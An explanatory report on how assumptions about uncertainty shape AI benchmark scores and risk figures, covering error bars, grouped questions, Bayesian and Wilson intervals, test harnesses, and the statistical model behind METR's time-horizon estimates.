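# How assumptions about uncertainty shape combined AI benchmark scores and expert risk estimates

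## What goes into these headline figures, and where do assumptions about uncertainty enter?

Most people follow the progress and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through a few headline figures, such as a score on a capability index, the length of task an AI system can complete, a yearly count of harmful incidents, or a panel's probability of catastrophe. Each figure is a single number that combines many uncertain measurements and judgements. To combine them, analysts have to make assumptions about the errors in them, and reasonable analysts can make different assumptions and arrive at different numbers.

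One well-known figure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an AI system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. About 15% of METR's test tasks are public, and an AI system might have seen them in training, so an analyst could defensibly leave them out. When METR (2026) left them out in a March 2026 note, the estimate dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the note presents the lower number as a reasonable alternative, not as a correction.

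The drop to 7 hours looks much less alarming given the uncertainty in the 12-hour estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes 7. METR has since published further evaluations, in November's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its updated plot draws on much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Opus 4.6 estimate is still a useful example because METR explained in unusual detail how it got the number.

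### Three kinds of input

Benchmark results measure how often an AI system succeeds at a fixed set of tasks under test conditions. In March 2026, METR's suite held about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each system tried each task several times, and METR marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output, because they leave out how attackers behave, what they aim at and exactly how the damage would happen.

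Incident counts measure harm more directly, but they include only events that someone noticed, reported and attributed to AI. They also cover only past events, and the gravest AI risks have few or no recorded incidents. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggests past reports of harm as one source of evidence on how severe an outcome can be. It also suggests that assessors list credible outcomes that have no record of occurring, so that they don't miss rare, severe ones.

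Analysts get expert probabilities through expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting numerical judgements, usually with ranges. Nobody can observe how often a one-off catastrophe occurs, so an answer of 5% expresses how strongly the expert expects it, given what they know. Wilson and colleagues recommend comparing such probabilities to familiar chances. An expert who puts the chance of some AI failure between 25% and 50% thinks it is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one.

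A headline figure may be based on a share of tasks passed, a number of events or a degree of belief. These are different kinds of quantity, and some models of cyberattack risk use all three. In each case, analysts work in four stages: they measure the inputs, describe their errors, combine them and summarise the result.

### Measuring the inputs

Benchmark scores rest on the assumption that the chosen tasks represent the work people care about. How much this assumption matters depends on how far the tasks change. When METR (2026) moved to an enlarged task suite in January and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI models, the new values mostly stayed within the old intervals. Time horizons can differ much more across subject areas. In a METR (2026) piece from the same month, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors reported that the method gives fairly similar horizons for mathematics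 but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for vision-based computer use.

Automatic scoring also narrows the sample, because a program can only grade tasks with a clear right answer. In the November update, METR added work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that when AI models designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. A suite of only automatically graded tasks could not have revealed that weakness.

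The human completion times used to measure task difficulty are also uncertain. METR pays skilled contractors to do the tasks and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. METR thinks its times are probably too long because the contractors have less background in each task than someone who does such work daily. A more fundamental doubt is whether human time tracks difficulty for an AI system at all. METR counts this and the mix of tasks among the biggest sources of uncertainty in its results.

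People who read a rising incident count as rising harm assume that the share of events reported has stayed roughly constant. Quoting an expert panel's probability estimate similarly involves assuming that the panel's views are typical of informed opinion and that its members understood the question the same way.

### Describing the errors

No input is exact, so the next step is to make assumptions about the size of the errors, the shape of their distribution and whether they are correlated. These assumptions make up the error structure. A drive to the airport can illustrate most of these ideas.

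Uncertainty can come from chance variation or from lack of knowledge (technically, aleatory and epistemic uncertainty). Because of chance variation, the same drive at the same hour can take 41 minutes on Monday and 48 on Tuesday, however well the driver knows the road. A driver who doesn't know whether a bridge on the route is closed today lacks knowledge that a phone call would provide. An AI system that passes a task on one attempt and fails on the next shows chance variation, and running it more often gives a more precise estimate of its success rate. If no human tester has finished a task, the time an expert would need for it is a gap in knowledge, and further runs of the AI system don't reveal that time.

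Touzet and colleagues hold that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely of this epistemic kind. Historical data are scarce, outside researchers often lack access to the systems, and even developers have no full blueprint because they train the systems on data instead of designing them part by part. Standard statistics handle chance variation well, but Wilson and colleagues consider observed frequencies insufficient for describing lack of knowledge and point to subjective probabilities for that purpose.

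How much results vary can matter as much as their average. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a rule of thumb from employment law, which treats a hiring process as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's. If two processes both have an average ratio of 85%, the one with more variable results is over 60% more likely to produce an unfair outcome in their illustration. If the average is 75%, already below the threshold, more variation makes an unfair outcome less likely. The hiring studies they reviewed reported results without an estimate of variability 75% of the time. The 80% threshold is also uncertain, because it rests on legal precedent and no evidence shows that it marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

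Some analyses also need a prior, the probability distribution given to an unknown quantity before the data at hand are used. A commuter who has driven to the airport for ten years expects the drive to take about 45 minutes, and one slow trip barely changes her estimate. A visitor with no idea what to expect will take the time of that one trip as his best guess. Their estimates would agree after a hundred trips, but for many questions about AI risk there is only one relevant observation or none. A year without a serious incident fits the belief that such incidents almost never happen, and it fits nearly as well the belief that they happen every few years. Estimates on such questions depend mostly on the prior, which is a good reason to publish it.

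### Combining them

Analysts combine many inputs into one number using a rule, usually a statistical model. For the drive, the rule might be distance divided by average speed. The driver may be unsure whether the average speed is 50 or 60 kilometres an hour. This doubt about the values put into the model is called parameter uncertainty. The formula also leaves out the time spent looking for a parking space, and a better estimate of the speed won't fix that. Doubt about the form of the model, meaning its steps, links and curves, is called structural uncertainty.

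In METR's case, the rule is an S-shaped curve along which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve's position and steepness are parameters determined by the data. The choice of this particular S-shape is a structural assumption, and other shapes fit about as well.

Combining estimates also requires an assumption about dependence, the tendency of two uncertain inputs, or two experts' errors, to be high or low together. Heavy rain, for example, slows both the motorway and the shuttle bus from the car park, so a traveller who treats the two delays as unrelated will underestimate the chance of both on the same day and miss more flights than expected. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. A system that solves one task in a family will probably solve the others, so twenty successes in one family provide less information than twenty successes on unrelated tasks.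 Similarly, experts who have read the same papers can all be wrong in the same direction. Averaging tends to cancel independent errors but not shared ones, so an analysis that ignores dependence usually overstates the certainty of the average. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this problem.

Combining several experts' probabilities for the same event into one is called pooling. Every pooling rule involves an assumption about how much weight an outlying expert deserves.

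When the inputs are ranges rather than single values, the usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws input values at random many times and computes the result each time to get a distribution of results. For the airport trip, a computer would simulate ten thousand journeys, drawing the weather, traffic and parking for each, then add up the minutes and count how often the trip takes more than an hour. mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term*, a glossary entry for users of simulation software, states the general principle that a joint distribution for the inputs "induces" a distribution for the output. The distribution needs to be joint here because rain affects both the motorway and the shuttle. If the simulation ignores that connection, the resulting distribution will be wrong, even with ten thousand journeys.

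### Summarising the result

A headline figure reduces a distribution to one number, and the choice of number matters when the data are lopsided. Suppose 19 drives in 20 take about 45 minutes and the twentieth takes three hours. The median, or middle value, is 45 minutes, while the mean is nearly 52. The median is more useful to a traveller planning for a typical day, but a taxi firm that pays its drivers by the hour needs the mean. Human task times are skewed in the same way, with a few very slow attempts. METR averages them with the geometric mean, which uses logarithms and so reduces the influence of the slow attempts. According to METR's January note, using the ordinary mean would make the averaged times, against which METR measures every AI system, about 25% longer.

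Careful reports add a range around the estimate, called an interval, such as "45 minutes, and between 40 and 75 on most days". A confidence interval is based on repeated sampling. If analysts repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples, 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. A credible interval is calculated from a prior and data, and it contains the unknown value with a stated probability, provided one accepts the prior. METR reports confidence intervals. It redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, refits the curve each time, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 4.6, that range runs from less than half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. By Cotra's count, only 19 of the software tasks would take a human longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time, so the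 data contain few failures to show where its ability runs out.

An interval accounts only for the sources of error included in its model. For example, a range of travel times calculated from last month's weekday drives doesn't account for holiday traffic, however many drives it includes. METR redraws the sample of tasks but treats the recorded human time for each task as exact, so its interval omits errors in those times. The March note suggests that even the better-founded times can easily be off by a factor of two or three.

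In November 2026, METR reported on how much faster Anthropic had been improving its models, after working with the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmarks showed a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the true figure could lie in a wider range, from 1.3 to 3, partly because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. A sampling calculation does not account for either problem. The choice of data also affected the estimate. Anthropic had earlier published 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models not yet released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of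 the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully follow the reasoning.

### How wide is the result, and what drives it?

Uncertainty analysis measures how wide the range around an estimate is once the uncertainty in all its inputs is carried through the calculation, while sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs or assumptions that width comes from. The Joint Research Centre's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a page from the European Commission's research service, describes sensitivity analysis as apportioning the uncertainty in a model's output to the different sources of uncertainty in its inputs, and recommends running it together with uncertainty analysis.

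In the airport example, uncertainty analysis suggests allowing between 40 and 75 minutes. Sensitivity analysis might show that most of that spread comes from the bridge, in which case the driver would do better to call about the bridge than to time the motorway more carefully.

This difference matters in AI forecasting. The AI Futures timelines model projects when AI systems will first be able to take over coding work, and one of its parameters describes how the difficulty of each further doubling of the time horizon changes. According to the January METR note, this parameter alone can move the projected date from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on it. Readers who see only a wide band of dates learn that the forecast is uncertain. If they also know about the parameter, they can see where new evidence could narrow the band, and they have reason to ask any forecaster who quotes a single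 year what value they used for it.

An uncertainty analysis or a sensitivity analysis can mislead when it appears alone. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is an uncertainty analysis, and it doesn't show that five public tasks from a single test set account for most of the gap between the estimates of 12 and 7 hours. The recalculation on private tasks is a small sensitivity analysis that shows the effect of one choice, but not how far the estimate would move if several choices changed at once. An interval is normally computed under a single specification, meaning one complete set of analysis choices, so measuring how much those choices matter requires recomputing the figure under other specifications.

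## How wide should the error bar on a benchmark score be?

The simplest benchmark score is a pass rate on one benchmark, such as 70% of 200 questions. Its error bar takes a few lines to calculate, yet most scores appear without one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that AI developers usually print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviewed acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. In 79% of the 210, the main or only result was a pass/fail proportion, usually without an interval.

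The same 70% score can have an error bar of ±6 or ±12 points, depending on what the analyst assumes about the questions.

### Independent questions

Suppose each question gives the AI model a chance p of passing, and the result on one question provides no information about the next. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the total over n questions has variance n × p(1 − p), and the average has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

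SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of p = 0.7 on n = 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.21/200), or 3.2 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95% interval is therefore 70% ± 6 points. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions.

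This version of the formula holds only for pass/fail scores. Scores with partial credit usually vary less. Miller noticed that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used the pass/fail formula for fractional scores, which made some of its intervals too wide.

### Grouped questions

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one text or repeat one question in several languages, so passes and failures tend to come together, as in METR's families of similar tasks. Let ρ be the correlation between two results in the same group, and m the number of questions per group. The variance of a group's total then includes m terms for the single questions and m(m − 1) terms for the pairs (counting each pair in both orders), and each pair term is ρ times as large as a single-question term. Compared with independent questions, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

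design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 200 questions cover 20 texts, with 10 questions on each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. This widens the error bar by a factor of √3.7, from ±6 to ±12 points, and makes the benchmark only as informative as 54 independent questions. Writing more questions about the same 20 texts would barely help, since even an unlimited number would only narrow the error bar to ±11. Spreading the original 200 questions over 40 texts would narrow it to ±9. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this distinction between sources and problems to planning how precise an evaluation will be.

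Real groups differ in size, so Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates the correlation from the scores. For each pair of questions in a group, it multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the products to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the method raised the standard error of one Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 grade-school maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The design effect formula gives a ρ of about 0.28 for MGSM, so the 0.3 in the example is realistic. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%, which implies a ρ of about 0.1.

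### What the questions are a sample of

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions, so even a score on a fixed exam has sampling error. The error bar describes how different the score might have been if the benchmark's makers had drawn other questions. METR makes a similar assumption when it redraws task families to calculate its intervals.

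*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and choosing them adds no uncertainty. Two AI models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that one is better at that kind of question.

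Most readers care about generalized accuracy, but benchmark makers have no list of all possible questions to draw from at random. They write the questions they can think of, keep the ones they can grade and often discard those that are easy for current AI models. The error bar is therefore a fair guide to how a model would score on another batch of questions produced the same way, but not necessarily to how well it would do the work people want done.

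### Repeated runs

Part of the error comes from run-to-run chance. If each question is run K times, the variance of the average score is:

(variance between questions + average variance within a question/K)/n

Only the second term shrinks with more runs. In Miller's example, the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. On 200 such questions, the error bar would fall from ±7 points to ±4 at best. Counting 200 questions run ten times as 2,000 questions repeats the grouping mistake, because the ten answers to each question form a group.

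Whether to add runs or questions depends on which term is larger. NIST found that a set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, so extra questions would narrow the error bar more than extra runs. The pattern was reversed on judging whether arguments are logically valid, where extra runs would help more.

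Some evaluators try to remove random variation between runs by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Miller advises against this. On a true/false test, a temperature of zero can turn a 60% chance of passing into a certain pass and a 40% chance into a certain fail. In his example, that triples the part of the variance that repeated runs cannot reduce.

### Comparing two AI models

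Suppose a second AI model scores 77% on the same 200 independent questions. If an analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, their variances add up, and the 7-point lead has an error bar of almost ±9 points. But both models probably found many of the same questions hard. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which calculates the standard error from the difference between the models on each question. This subtracts twice the covariance of the two scores from the summed variance. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the error bar falls to about ±6 points, which is smaller than the lead.

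A common shortcut is to check whether the two models' separate intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for repeated runs, recommends declaring a difference only if they don't overlap. Here the intervals run from 64% to 76% and from 71% to 83%, so that rule would miss a difference that the paired comparison detects. The rule is cautious, but it discards information whenever both models have answered the same questions.

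Miller calculates that even a paired comparison needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate. This assumes that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions and don't vary randomly between runs. He therefore suggests that new benchmarks include at least 1,000 questions.

### When the normal approximation fails

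Many newer benchmarks are far smaller, because difficult questions with reliable answers are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks. The central limit theorem (CLT) in the title justifies the normal approximation only for large samples.

The formula fails most clearly on a perfect score. If an AI model passes 30 questions out of 30, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is also zero. The formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though a model that sometimes fails could also pass all 30 questions.

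A Bayesian calculation avoids this by starting with a prior. A uniform prior treats every true pass rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true rate is θ, the chance of 30 passes in a row is θ³⁰, and combining that with the uniform prior gives a probability of t³¹ that the true rate lies below t. Setting t³¹ to 0.05 gives t = 0.908, so with this prior, after 30 passes out of 30, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is above about 91%. If an analyst had seen similar models pass about 100 of 120 earlier questions and built that record into the prior, the limit would drop to about 82%, because with only 30 questions the prior can affect the result as much as the test does.

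An older method, the Wilson score interval of 1927, gives a sensible answer without a prior. It finds the true pass rates that are compatible with the observed score, calculating the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. For a score of 30 out of 30, its two-sided 95% interval runs from 89% to 100%.

To test such methods, Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known true pass rates. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller benchmarks. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also contained the true rate less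 often than they should have. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size.

This comparison favours the Bayesian intervals, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the intervals used as their prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. On small tests, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, but they generally still contained the true rate at least as often as the normal ones. The case against the normal approximation on small tests remains strong, but there is less reason to prefer Bayesian intervals to Wilson's for a single score on independent questions, where both perform well.

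The gap was larger when questions were grouped. On small tests, only a Bayesian model with the groups built in reached the stated level, while the ordinary and clustered standard errors both fell short. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for this setting. But statisticians have developed corrections for standard errors in grouped samples, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites one that Bell and McCaffrey published in 2002.

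Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works well enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough. They add that the alternatives take almost no computation and do no worse on large benchmarks. Not all later work has adopted their Bayesian remedy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small evaluations, uses a non-Bayesian framework, though it concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for Bayesian methods. It treats the choice between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods as less urgent than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty at all.

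### Hierarchical models

Grouped data also raise the question of how much to trust each group's own score. Suppose the AI model that scored 70% overall got only 4 out of 10 on one text. Taking 40% at face value relies on ten questions, while using 70% ignores the possibility that this text is harder. A hierarchical model treats the groups' true pass rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with them. Each group's estimate then moves towards the overall average, an effect known as shrinkage or partial pooling. To a good approximation, the weight on the group's own score is:

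mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the weight is 0.81, and the estimate for the difficult text is 46%. A ρ of 0.3 means the texts' true pass rates have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the weight would fall to 0.11 and the estimate would rise to 67%. The spread between groups therefore affects both the group estimates and the error bar on the overall score.

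Twenty groups give reasonable evidence about that spread, but three do not. For example, a model might score 5, 7 and 9 on three groups of ten questions. If the groups were equally hard, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time, so the scores are compatible with no real spread. In that case, the overall score of 70% has an error bar of ±16 points. But the scores are also compatible with a spread whose standard deviation is 25 points, which widens the error bar to ±31. A full Bayesian analysis averages over all possible spreads, but with three groups the weights in that average come largely from the prior.

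Bowyer and colleagues set the prior in their grouped model on a parameter for how similar the groups are. Translated into correlations, it gives about a 90% probability that ρ is above 0.3. Miller's figures for MGSM and RACE-H both imply correlations below 0.3. On a benchmark with hundreds of groups, the data would outweigh the prior. With only a handful of groups as similar as RACE-H's, the error bars would tend to be too wide. The simulations couldn't reveal this, because their checks changed the overall pass rates but still drew the similarity of the groups from the distribution the model assumed.

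Analysts nonetheless use hierarchical models because advanced evaluations have several layers, such as repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas, and measuring every combination well is too expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a general Bayesian framework for such data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies the framework to check whether ending an evaluation early changes the conclusions. Some of the models in that paper pool only three test conditions, few enough that the prior on the spread between conditions can affect the results.

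*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet, had a similar problem with its five laboratory tasks. The analysts fitted some models that treated the tasks separately and others that pooled them, then chose a pooled model because it better predicted results left out of the fitting. They used weakly informative priors, which rule out extreme values but otherwise constrain the estimates little. Predictive accuracy is a sound reason to pool, but five tasks provide little information about how much the effect of AI help varies from task to task.

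NIST recommends a related method, generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a draw from a common distribution. Using data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST shows that the method can produce narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data. NIST wants evaluators to state their statistical model and its assumptions. It also sought comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft guide to running automated benchmarks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

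### Faulty questions and the test harness

None of these intervals account for errors that recur every time evaluators repeat a test. Suppose the marking key has wrong answers for 10 of the 200 questions. An AI model that answers every question correctly would score 95%, with a Wilson interval of 91% to 97%, which excludes its true accuracy of 100%. With 2,000 questions and the same share of wrong answers in the key, the interval would be narrower but still centred near 95%.

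Statistical models can help find such questions. NIST used AI models' answers to estimate the difficulty of every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Humans and AI models may find different things hard, or the labels may be wrong. An unexpectedly high difficulty estimate is a reason for an expert to check the answer key, but the estimate alone doesn't show whether the question is hard or faulty.

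The test harness can make a much larger difference. A harness is the software that presents tasks to an AI model, passes on its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so the pass-rate formula doesn't apply directly. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's new model on two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

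| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores on the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%, though at different effort settings. At maximum effort on both, the gap is 36 points, three times the ±12 of the grouped example. Changing the effort setting moves the Standard score by 45 points but the Provider Adapter score by only about 3, so an analyst who measured the effect on one harness would get the wrong answer for the other.

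OpenAI had argued for the change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a similar effect.

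ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The two harnesses measure different things, so neither gives the true score. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. Adding the harness to a hierarchical model as another random layer wouldn't solve the problem, because a spread estimated from two harnesses would be even less certain than one estimated from three groups of questions.

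The labels matter most when people compare models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter, but Sol's came from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92.

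## How much does METR's time horizon change when its statistical model changes?

METR calculates a time horizon from the same pass/fail results as an ordinary benchmark score, but fits a curve to them to express AI capabilities in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced this approach. The curve requires assumptions that a pass rate doesn't. These assumptions had little effect while AI systems failed most of METR's long tasks, but they matter more now that the best systems pass many of them.

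### The curve and its two parameters

METR gives each AI system a horizon h and a steepness β. The chance that the system completes a task that takes a human time t is:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β makes success fall off faster as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

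The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h was 12 hours, and the figures in METR's March 2026 note imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. At that value, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 37% chance on a 30-hour one.

To find h and β, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood, which measures how probable the curve makes the observed results:

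Σ w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over about 230 tasks in about 80 families. S is the share of attempts (typically eight per task) that the system passed, and the weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The design-effect formula for grouped questions gives the same weight if results within a family of that size have a correlation of 0.2. METR found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

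METR calculates confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws task families, then tasks, then attempts. It recalculates the weights for each redrawn sample and treats every AI system separately. But the systems face the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be easy raises all their horizons together. According to METR's January 2026 piece on the limits of time horizons, comparisons between systems are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

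### How easy tasks affect the horizon

The log-likelihood drops sharply when a confident prediction is wrong. A failure lowers it by 6.9 points if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success, and by 3.9 points if it predicted 98%. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds, so the best-fitting curve has to be flat enough to allow for those failures. Because the curve has only one steepness, it also becomes flatter for long tasks.

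Many failures on very long tasks would counteract this flattening, but METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 passed many of the longest ones. A flatter curve through the same middle region reaches 80% success at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. METR demonstrated the effect by replacing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this strictly improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. No other system's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

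Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's analysis flattened the curves further. The code used regularisation, which keeps parameters small to avoid fitting noise. It subtracted β² from ten times the log-likelihood, which pulled every curve's steepness towards zero, where success wouldn't depend on task length. When METR corrected this on 3 March, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%. For weak systems, the penalty had tended to shorten the 50% horizon, because most of their results are failures on tasks longer than h. The mistake therefore made growth from old to new systems look slightly too fast.

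### Other curves

METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that no task counts as a certain success. Another uses a Cauchy curve, whose thick tails allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. A third, from survival analysis, treats failure as an event that occurs at some point during the task. Several assume no particular curve shape and smooth success rates across tasks of similar length. Across the methods METR considered reasonable, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Compared with the standard curve, the alternatives lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

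A curve that fits existing results closely may still predict new ones badly, so METR compared the methods by cross-validation. It left out all of a system's attempts on one task family, fitted the curve to the rest, predicted the missing results and repeated this for every family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all AI systems predicted best. METR arrived at this curve by pulling each system's steepness (β) towards the average instead of towards zero and finding that predictions kept improving the harder it pulled. The note's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, about 30% shorter than the published one.

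Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison with 26 AI systems. The version with a shared steepness outperformed METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They then dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, log t. Replacing log t with a flexible curve, f(log t), shared by all 26 systems improved the predictions again. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate curve to each system.

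The shared curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In METR's suite, a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 3-minute one. An AI system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's models passed through most of the flat region between GPT-4 and o1. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes and o1's as 40 minutes.

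### Errors in the human times

All these curves treat the human times as exact, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of them are experts' estimates rather than measurements. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the best systems. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

In its March note, METR estimated that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging four human attempts narrows the factor of 3 to less than 2.

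These errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest recorded times, because METR overestimated many of those times, just as many of the top scorers on an exam were lucky. If a task recorded as taking 20 hours really takes 6, passing it makes an AI system look more capable than it is.

As a simple check, METR capped every task length at eight hours, reasoning that several tasks probably take at least that long. The cap lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which suggests that a few greatly overestimated task lengths are not the main reason those horizons are so long.

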